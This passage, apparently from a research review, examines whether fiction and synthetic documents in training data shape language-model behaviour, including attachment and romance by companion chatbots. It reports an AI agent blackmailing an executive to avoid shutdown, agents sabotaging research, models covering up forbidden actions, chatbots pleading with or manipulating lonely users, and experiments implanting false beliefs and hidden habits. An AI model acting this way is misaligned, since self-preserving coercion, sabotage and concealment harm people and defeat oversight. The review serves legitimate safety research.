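The researchers then post-trained all the models in the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on preferences between replies. The post-training data included examples of safe behaviour, but these were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception or power. The model with good examples throughout kept most of its advantage. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

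The model with bad examples throughout improved so much that it did better than both the ordinary and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train away from it. If so, villains in pretraining text would be useful, provided post-training discourages what they do.

That explanation doesn't cover everything. The same model had already improved early in midtraining, even though the share of bad documents hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. After post-training, the models that got bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end still did somewhat worse than the ordinary model. The timing of bad examples may therefore matter as much as their number, and most novels enter training early.

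A more direct test of the hypothesis is to tell the post-trained models that they are AIs. If models learn from ordinary text that AIs behave badly, this should lead the model trained on that text to make more misaligned choices. Adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised that model's misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the matched questions and from 29% to 39% on the held-out ones. It barely changed the filtered model's choices, as the hypothesis predicts.

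But the same sentence had the opposite effect on three other chat models, Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo. Llama 2's misaligned choices fell from 44% to 30%. The effect of negative portrayals of AI in pretraining text evidently doesn't have to last, since these models were presumably trained on ordinary text about AI too. Their post-training may have taught them a better idea of what an AI assistant does.

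### When stories alone did not help

Tice and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with fiction alone. They rewrote public-domain books to include a kind and loyal AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful AI companion. This set had 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens. Another set had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special symbol instead of the word "AI". The researchers added each set to the midtraining data of a model whose earlier training text they had filtered.

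Both sets did much worse than the synthetic documents on the test of misaligned choices. Most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters, so it contains little about how an AI should behave. The synthetic documents were short and dealt directly with the kinds of situation in the test. The researchers also suspected that a small model can't generalize from a story about a friendly companion on a raft to a decision about resisting shutdown.

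When the researchers told the model trained on stories about the special being that it *was* this being, it did make fewer misaligned choices than a model trained on ordinary text. Some of that difference probably came from the filtering, which reduces misaligned choices by itself. But the result suggests that a model can learn good conduct from a fictional character and still not show it when acting as an AI assistant, much as the models in *Story Imprinting* showed different habits under different system prompts.

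This is the closest that Tice and colleagues came to testing novels, and the result is some evidence against the idea that fiction has a large effect on the Assistant. But it is an unfair test of what a model could learn from such novels, because Huck's AI companion is an example of how to be a friend and none of the questions were about friendship.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has made the best-known claim that fiction caused an AI to misbehave. The claim concerns a test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). An AI agent with access to a company's email discovers that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to tell his wife. Claude Opus 4 made this threat in up to 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in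 80%.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the model's misbehaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in this situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers concluded that the misconduct came mostly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the test had the model working alone with tools. When they repeated a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards had been teaching blackmail, misconduct should have risen.

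This makes pretraining a likely source, but pretraining data includes far more than fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. They say it "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs.

To test whether the model was stepping outside its trained character, the researchers changed the AI's name in a related scenario where an agent could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Safety training seems to have become partly tied to the name Claude, so that using another name brought back more of the older behaviour.

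The result fits persona selection, but it doesn't show where the older behaviour came from. A model could learn from novels, news reports, forum arguments or AI safety papers that AIs sabotage research. To isolate the effect of science fiction, researchers would need to train a model on everything else, and neither Anthropic nor Tice and colleagues did this. The name test also didn't involve blackmail, so applying its result to the threats against the executive requires a further assumption.

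In its public statement, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which is broader than fiction. Much of the coverage narrowed this to fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web was more cautious, calling the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete and pointing out that the researchers had built the scenario to put the model under pressure. The 96% blackmail rate therefore doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail people in ordinary use.

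Blaming novelists also overlooks Anthropic's role. Even if science fiction taught Claude how a cornered computer behaves, Anthropic chose what to train on and what its safety training covered. The company itself attributes much of the problem to gaps in that safety training. Claude had learned to behave well in chats despite the science fiction, but it misbehaved in situations the training had not covered.

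### Stories written as a remedy

Anthropic's researchers next tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave by training it on different stories. They used a pretrained model to write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples. They trained a comparison model on only the chat examples.

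The stories significantly reduced misconduct, though none was meant to be about blackmail or the other tests. This is better evidence for an effect of fiction than the name test, because the stories were the difference between the two models. It doesn't prove that older stories caused the problem, because good examples could also reduce a habit that the model had learned from forum posts.

A second set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, is more relevant to relationships. Its characters showed what Kutasov and colleagues call good "mental health". They set healthy boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed composed in difficult conversations, many of which were ordinary exchanges with users. The narration described the characters' thoughts and how they dealt with their emotions. In the spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting*, models took on preferences that appeared only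 in the narration.

Adding these stories to the earlier training documents cut blackmail and other misconduct in the tests by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so a rate of 30% would fall to between 10% and about 23%. Some of this drop may be due to the extra text, because in other experiments blackmail kept falling as the researchers added more documents about the constitution, up to about 350 million tokens.

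Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of the stories matters. They believe that psychological health is important, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well. Settling this would require comparing two sets of stories of equal length about equally kind AIs, where only the AIs in one set have boundaries and composure. Until somebody does that, we can't conclude from the result that a model learns boundaries from characters who have them.

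Combining documents about the constitution with many positive stories produced the largest reduction, lowering blackmail from 65% to 19% (Cohen's h of about 0.97). That effect is for the whole mixture, and the documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A document collection with only some stories had lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, so most of the reduction can't be attributed to fiction.

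Training on conversations also worked, and it took less text. In one dataset of 3 million tokens, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful answers. Training on it cut the average rate of misconduct from 22% to nearly zero across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution better, training lowered the rate only to 19%.

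In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the model's own conduct improved. Similarly, a model trained to give thoughtful advice about a jealous partner might become less possessive towards its own users, even without training on love stories. The careful wording of the advice seems to matter a great deal, so a large collection of ordinary advice columns might do much less.

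Several differences could explain why stories worked for Anthropic when they had failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories were about AIs living up to a detailed description of good character, while the AIs in Tice and colleagues' rewritten books were often minor characters. Anthropic also used larger models and observed what they did in a scenario, whereas Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two answers. The amount of text isn't the reason, since the rewritten books had about 60 times as many tokens as Anthropic's first set of stories.

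### Whether the effects last

Anthropic tested whether later training would undo the effects by putting four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had trained on documents about the constitution, and one had not. The versions that behaved better beforehand still did afterwards. However, this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what three of the versions had learned from the documents. Training that rewards keeping users in a conversation would be a harder test of whether stories about healthy boundaries have a lasting effect.

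Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found much less persistence. They trained Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal and beneficial. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%.

The researchers then trained both versions on ordinary chat examples that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were 52% and 52%. The documents' advantage had disappeared, though nothing in the later training argued against caring for animals. (The comparison was uneven from the start, because the version trained on documents had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens.)

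Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that was already a chat assistant, while Tice's team added them before any chat training. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary chat examples still greatly reduced its compassion. The amount of text may matter more, since even the smallest set of documents that Tice's team added was about 100 times as large as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

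If the amount of text is what matters, the effects of romance in pretraining could last better than those of a few thousand synthetic documents. But romance shows many incompatible ways of treating a partner, whereas the synthetic documents were consistent with each other. None of these experiments tested a large body of text with conflicting examples.

An effect can also last without generalizing far. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anybody in this test. Given how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in other situations, a perfect score on one test is weak evidence about a model's character.

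Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful seven months after the blackmail research came out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents happened after Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in the test.

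Lindsey was describing alignment training in general, so his assessment doesn't contradict the finding that stories improved behaviour in scenarios they didn't describe. But his assessment makes it risky to assume that the improvement extends much further. The scenarios in Anthropic's main tests all offer an AI agent a harmful way to reach a goal, and a model could learn to reject such options without changing how it treats a lonely user.

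After training on documents about the constitution, the models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the Claude persona. Similarly, a model could learn from many stories that a good AI companion respects goodbyes, and describe this accurately, without always behaving that way itself.

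### What this means for relational conduct

None of these studies reports how a model behaves in a friendship or a romance. Anthropic trained a model on stories about boundaries and composure, but reported the stories' effects only on blackmail and similar misconduct. In the blackmail test, the agent threatened an executive to avoid being shut down. This resembles a companion chatbot's pleading, since both pressure a person not to end something, but the agent had no reason to want the executive's company.

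The available personality measures suggest that the effects of such training can be narrow. Tice and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire on five broad traits, including agreeableness and emotional stability. The good examples had greatly changed the models' choices about deception and power but barely changed their answers on these traits. The documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on such traits.

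The study of animal compassion is more encouraging. The training documents never mentioned people, yet the model also became more compassionate towards people than a comparison model trained on documents about urban density. The difference persisted after further training on ordinary chats. The test had only 15 questions, some about other topics, but the result suggests that concern for one kind of being can spread to another. A model might therefore learn a relational goal, such as the person's own good, from stories that aren't about relationships.

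Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a larger effect from documents saying that AI assistants care about animals than from documents praising animal welfare without mentioning AI. This result supports the self-fulfilling hypothesis more than *Story Imprinting* does. The two results may differ because statements about AI assistants describe the model directly, whereas a story about an AI shows only what one character did. If so, an article claiming that chatbots get attached to their users could do more to make a model clingy than a novel about a robot in love.

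Stories about boundaries might reduce clinging, but it depends on which boundaries they show. An AI that stays calm while a user insults it is setting a limit on how others may treat it, whereas letting a fond user leave means respecting the user's limits, often when there is no conflict. Thousands of stories could teach a model to set its own limits, and it could still plead with a user who says goodnight after an hour of happy conversation.

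## How assistants and companion chatbots behave in relationships, and why

In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent about two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It called itself Sydney. After Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide, the chatbot told him that it loved him. When he replied that he was happily married, it told him that he wasn't. Roose changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him some advice and then told him again that it loved him.

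The chatbot came closer to pursuing a goal than in most cases on record, because it answered Roose's objection and returned to the subject of love after he dropped it. But a model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far, and by then much of the conversation consisted of declarations of love, so even a model with no goal would tend to produce more of them. Microsoft soon limited chats to five turns, which was a sensible remedy if their length was the problem.

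### How assistants answer affection

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (*INTIMA*, 2025) tested how ordinary assistants respond to users who treat them as companions. They used 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship to define 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages showing these behaviours. In one, the user thanks the assistant for being the only one who truly understands.

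Four models answered each message once, and a fifth model rated the answers. An answer counted as reinforcing companionship if it flattered the user, claimed human-like qualities, invited the user to keep talking, or suggested that AI is better than people. It counted as keeping boundaries if it declined a human role, mentioned its limits as a program, or referred the user to professionals or other people.

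Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 all reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. Gemma did so most and Phi-4 least. Gemma called a user's wish to give it a name "a really thoughtful idea", while Phi-4 told a user with romantic feelings that it wasn't a person and had no feelings. The models rarely presented themselves as better than human company.

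Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users wrote about love or friendship. But when they wrote about loneliness, grief or other troubles, it set boundaries as rarely as Gemma did. A test of how a model handles romance may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats a lonely person who isn't in love with it.

These results show enacting, since nobody had given the models a role. However, the criteria were loose enough that even a follow-up question could count as an attempt to keep the user talking. Because each message got only one reply, the results also can't show whether a model would try something else if the user lost interest. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that such behaviour emerges naturally when developers train models to follow instructions, but they didn't test any model before that training.

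Longer conversations are a harder test for a model. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users, including a student with homework and a recently widowed man, in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some conversations the user grew attached to the chatbot, came to depend on it, treated it as a person, or did all three. In the control conversations the user did none of these. Six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more when the user did all three than in the control.

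Models from the same company behaved much alike, with larger differences between models from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that choices such as post-training matter more than a model's size. They may be right, but models from one company may also share pretraining data, so the pattern doesn't rule out an influence from fiction in that data.

It is uncertain how much the user's behaviour changed each model's replies. Two AI judges largely agreed on how the models ranked, but they reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. The simulated user also had instructions to keep pressing when a model resisted, so the test mostly measures how readily a model gives way rather than whether the relationship is one of its goals.

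### Attachment questionnaires

Psychologists describe adults' attachment to their partners by two tendencies: anxiety, or worry about rejection, and avoidance, or discomfort with closeness. People low in both have a secure style, while those who are anxious but not avoidant have a preoccupied style and may repeatedly seek reassurance.

In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (August 2026), Zhou, Guan and Zhang gave 32 models a standard attachment questionnaire ten times each. It has 36 items rated from 1 to 7, and they treated an average above 4 as high. By this rule, 26 models were secure, none was avoidant, and six were preoccupied, including GPT-4o and two Llama models.

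The attachment-style labels exaggerate the differences between the models. GPT-5.2 was classified as secure with an average anxiety score of 4.0, while GPT-4o was classified as preoccupied with an average of 4.1. Describing an attachment style in the prompt had a much larger effect, raising GPT-3.5's anxiety score from 4.7 to 6.9 or lowering it to 1.8, depending on the style. Models answer the questionnaire as if they had close relationships, so it mainly measures how they voice someone who does.

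Zhou and colleagues also had some of the models talk to each other as friends or couples, and the prompts changed these conversations too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was secure by default, got an overall quality rating of 3.87 out of 5. Its rating rose to 4.34 with a preoccupied prompt and fell to 2.31 with a dismissing one, meaning avoidant but not anxious. But GPT-3.5, which was preoccupied by default, rose from 4.04 to 4.45 with a secure prompt. The raters evidently disliked avoidant behavior, but they did not consistently prefer anxious behavior.

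### What happens in real conversations

Tests with simulated users can't measure how often relationships go wrong in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. All three problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

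In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording and the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Some users who sent these messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude was using its knowledge of courtship to direct the user's courtship of someone else, so a relational script can affect people's lives even when the model never follows it towards its own user.

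Some users have a romance with the chatbot itself. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, mostly while using GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels for romantic interest from the chatbot matched the human majority's on 19 of 20 messages checked.

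The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, or roughly 23% of their messages if they wrote about half of the total. The average across participants was 9.1%, so a few people with very long romances account for much of the total. Still, the chatbots expressed romantic interest at least five times in each of 14 of the 19 logs. They also followed a script of exclusivity: in an average of 7.7% of their messages, they claimed to offer a bond that no one else could.

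Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages at a similar point. People in love have more to say, so this doesn't show that the chatbots used romance to hold people's attention. Moore and colleagues recruited people who had come to harm, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users.

One participant had been writing a screenplay with the chatbot and grew attached to a recurring character. The participant asked the chatbot to play that character, and fell in love with the character after it wrote love letters. The story in the conversation may have mattered more here than any fiction in the model's training data.

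### The lovers that users ask for

Romance on companion platforms is often deliberate. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes a study of Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. In a sample of nearly 1,500 popular characters, the creators had designed about 63% for romance or intimacy. About 39% came from existing fandoms, such as anime or video games.

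Many companion characters follow the plots of romance fiction. The character is a chief executive, a celebrity or a mafia boss, and the user has less power. About a quarter of the popular characters involved such an imbalance, and some were written to be jealous or possessive. When one of these begs a user to stay, it is following its creator's description. But that description can't cover every situation, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about possessive lovers. This is probably where fiction in the training data most directly affects a relationship.

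People also ask general assistants for love stories. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved creating fiction. Users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of the fiction, and some of them requested versions of the same story for months. The conversations came from people who used a free research website and agreed to share their chats, so the proportion among all ChatGPT users could be quite different.

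Writing erotica on request is also voicing, but the stories users request can end up in training data, as they did with OLMo 3, and become examples for the next model.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Developers can change how a model treats people without changing its training data. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 to seek a relationship with users more or less strongly, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. At the high end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in users and showed an interest in them, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

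In a trial with 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. People were also sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health.

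Attachment peaked at a setting of about 0.5, and people liked the strongest version less. Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking each one's behavior was. The ratings rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28, not far below the one that produced the most attachment.

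Steering changed the model's default behavior, so this is enacting. It did not necessarily give the model a relational goal, because a model can confide in a user in every reply without acting any differently when the user decides to leave.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers' rules do include a relational goal, the person's own good. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It says that Claude should give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, has discouraged language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional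 reliance.

Moore and colleagues want a stricter rule that would stop general chatbots from expressing romantic interest or friendship. Checking whether a chatbot follows this rule would be easier than judging whether a particular kind of reliance is good for someone, but the rule would also forbid much harmless warmth.

Written rules show what a company intends, but a model can follow them without having the goal behind them. In *INTIMA*, Claude thanked a user who felt that only Claude understood them, then encouraged closer ties with people. It may have done so out of care for the user, or because such replies usually end that way. Researchers could test this by having the user reject the suggestion and seeing whether the model looks for another way to help.

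### Six possible causes of a clinging reply

A chatbot might tell a user who is leaving that it can't bear to be alone. Fiction in its training data is one of at least six possible causes, and several could act together.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction in pretraining | A model trained without love stories clings less, even after the same post-training | Both models cling equally |
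| A character written by a creator | Clinging depends on the character's description | It is just as common with an easygoing character or none |
| The user's own lead | The model becomes romantic after the user does | It declares love to users who have shown no affection |
| Reward for approval | Clinging grows during training on people's preferences | Raters dislike it, or it was as common before that stage |
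| Product design for retention | Clinging increases when a company instructs or rewards its model to prolong chats | The same model clings as much without those instructions or rewards |
| Direct fine-tuning | Clinging appears after training on examples of it | Removing the examples makes no difference |

The written character clearly matters, since changing the prompt affected attachment scores much more than changing the model did. But the assistants in *INTIMA* reinforced companionship even though they had no character to play, so a creator's description can't be the whole explanation.

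There is also good evidence that chatbots follow the user's lead. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did. Part of that figure reflects which conversations were romantic, since in those conversations the chatbot's expressions of interest would often follow the user's, whoever started the romance. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) had more control over what the user said, putting 300 relationship problems to two models in eight wordings each. Whether the user made a statement or asked a question made no systematic difference to how much the models agreed, but wording that assumed the user was right had a stronger influence. This result concerns agreement rather than affection, though a model that accepts a user's view of a quarrel may also accept the user's view that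 the user and the model are a couple.

Some chatbots go further than their users do. The simulated users in the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues only said they were logging off. Some people on Character.AI complain that characters become sexual too quickly and spoil the story. Roose hadn't flirted with Sydney. Something other than the user's affection must have contributed to the chatbots' behavior in these cases.

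Training that rewards user approval could explain much of the everyday warmth. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking most appealing in the first session. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. But participants in the Kirk trial liked the most intense version less, so training on approval should produce a moderately warm assistant, more likely to say "I'm always here for you" than "I exist solely for you."

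Design for retention better explains the more desperate replies, because a plea can keep people talking, as it did in the farewell experiment, even if they don't enjoy it. The contrast with Flourish is only circumstantial evidence, since the apps differ in many ways besides how they make money. A company could test this directly by running the same model with and without a reward for longer conversations.

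Fiction in pretraining has the weakest direct support as an explanation, because none of these studies varied it. The rise in relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025 is also hard to attribute to fiction unless newer models trained on much more of it or learned more from the same amount, while post-training changed a great deal in those years. Fiction could still affect what a model does once something else has made it affectionate.

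Direct fine-tuning can produce professions of attachment. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used 200 examples of an assistant expressing personal attachment while giving relationship advice. The researchers trained both an ordinary model and a version of it that already had a hidden habit of claiming an emotional bond on these examples. They did the same for six other hidden habits. When training could change only 10–20% of the adjustable parameters, the versions with a hidden habit learned the related behaviour more readily. When it could change too many, the difference disappeared because ordinary models learned the behaviour too.

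This method could also reveal a tendency that a model had picked up from fiction. Researchers could pretrain two models, one with love stories and one without, and then train both briefly to plead. If the model trained on love stories learned to plead from smaller changes, the stories had probably already inclined it to do so, even if neither model had pleaded in an ordinary chat.

A second design could show whether fiction and fine-tuning work together. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes training a model on documents about an invented character with two behaviours, then fine-tuning the model to show only one of them. The researchers check whether the other behaviour also appears, and compare the result with a model that never trained on the documents. For example, the two behaviours could be affection and pleading, with the model fine-tuned only to show affection. If pleading appeared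 only in the model that had trained on the documents, the documents must have linked the two.

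## Which findings about human audiences hold for models

Research on viewers and readers suggests seven predictions about how fiction should affect a language model. Some of them, such as the importance of absorption in the story, are uncertain even for people. Experiments on models don't clearly contradict any of the seven, but several haven't been tested.

| Prediction | Verdict for models | Nearest evidence |
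|---|---|---|
| More exposure has more effect | Mostly supported | More examples usually produce stronger false beliefs and more bad advice |
| Similar characters have more influence | Supported | The Assistant takes after helpful characters more than dismissive ones |
| Rewarded conduct has more influence | Untested | Marking conduct as forbidden hardly reduces its influence |
| Absorption increases the effect | Untested | Stories without a clear plot can change a model |
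| Genre matters more than total exposure | Supported for subject matter, untested for romance | A small share of text on one subject can change a model's choices |
| Personal experience weakens the effect | No direct equivalent | Models resist claims that contradict basic science |
| A fiction label gives little protection | Supported, mainly for facts | Models come to believe claims that the text itself calls false |

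### Amount and variety of text

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained chat models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Further documents increased acceptance most for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. In *Story Imprinting*, harmful advice to rude users also became more common as the share of sabotage stories rose.

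Cultivation theory makes a similar prediction for people, and *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) extends it to the effect of social media feeds on how users write. But repetition should have diminishing returns for a model, so it should learn very little from the thousandth scene of a dash to the airport. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token in a cliché that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.95 therefore gets a tenth of the push of a token it predicts with a probability of 0.5.

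The variety of documents matters as well as their number. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect tests such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. If stories work the same way, many copies of one romance plot could teach a model to describe the plot without changing its other behaviour much.

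More exposure usually has more effect, but an experimenter can't assume it will. In the main exception, Tice and colleagues found that examples of badly behaved AIs, spread throughout pretraining, made no difference on held-out questions.

### Characters, rewards and absorption

The affinity effect is good evidence that similar characters have more influence. It also appeared when the habits were talking like a pirate and using Shakespearean English, so it doesn't depend on bees and crows. Prestige could explain why GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters from elite universities, but Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models defer to prestige. Models were equally likely to believe a false claim whether it was attributed to well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. However, the documents in that study all supported one claim, while the university stories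 contrasted two kinds of character.

Nobody seems to have tested whether models learn a character's behavior more readily when the story rewards it, using stories that differ only in what happens to the character after the same act. Post-training uses rewards, but for the model's own replies. When a lover in a novel begs and wins his partner back, the model receives no reward. It is only trained to predict a reconciliation after begging.

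The finding about absorption is also untested in models. The stories in *Story Imprinting* changed models without having a clear plot, so suspense can't be necessary. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from documents that were consistent and stated the claim directly, while realism mattered much less. Absorption is supposed to persuade people partly by suppressing their objections, but a model may have no objections to suppress during training.

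### Genre and personal experience

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs made up only about 1% of the text but greatly changed the models' choices. Measuring only the total amount of text would not reveal this effect. In the pooled television research, total viewing mattered more than genre, perhaps because television programmes share many themes, whereas Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to teach one consistent lesson. Testing the effect of genre would require comparing romance with an equal amount of other fiction.

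A model has no break-ups or marriages to compare with a story, so its nearest equivalent to personal experience is what it learned from earlier text. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims in models. The probability a model gave to the false answer beforehand predicted fairly well how deeply it would later accept the claim (r² near 0.6 on most measures), and did so better than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility.

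Resistance could also be partial. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Little in a model's earlier training data would contradict the idea that people plead when a lover leaves, so a model should learn that part of the script easily. These tests measured factual belief, not conduct, so they don't show whether a model would resist pleading with its own users.

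### Text marked as false

Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference to most readers' beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar with models by putting a notice on every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also explained which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims.

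The models could understand the notices and, when asked, easily recognised that such a document was untrustworthy, but they didn't apply this judgement during training. People in Green and Brock's experiments often failed differently, by misremembering the label.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested longer, strongly worded notices placed before and after each document. It trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on invented subjects and measured how often the model's answers treated the content as false.

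| Invented subject | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres | 22% | 22% |
| A dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 subjects from other fields | 7% | 12% |

The dentist's figure without notices is very uncertain, so the notices probably didn't make matters worse, but they clearly didn't help much. Penman then trained a separate program to adjust how each document changed the model's weights. With this program and no notices, the model treated the content as false in 76% to 94% of answers. So a model can be trained to treat a text as fiction, but a written label doesn't reliably make it do so.

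Penman calls this problem negation neglect, a term from Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026). According to Penman, they found that it also affects conduct. A model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels. This suggests that a narrator's disapproval of a possessive husband might do little to stop a model from learning possessiveness. But a label differs from a plot in which the husband's wife leaves him, so the prediction about rewarded conduct remains untested.

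Models do respond to some signs of reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to give more weight to sources that appear reliable. Slocum and colleagues also found one kind of instruction that worked. In chat examples, they told the model that a set of facts was false and that it must pretend to believe them. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer believed the facts. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

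*Story Imprinting* is evidence that training on requested fiction can still be unsafe. The Assistant took on the characters' habits even though the user had asked for a story each time. An explicit instruction to pretend may protect a model where a request for a story doesn't, or false facts may be easier to contain than habits. Nobody has compared the two directly.

A novel also differs from a false news report that carries a warning, because other text often discusses the novel as fiction. This is presumably why chat models know that Hogwarts isn't a real school. That knowledge might stop a model from presenting Hogwarts as real. There is less reason to expect it to stop a model from picking up a character's conduct, because a model can know that Heathcliff is invented and still learn how he speaks to Cathy.

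### Learning from lines or from endings

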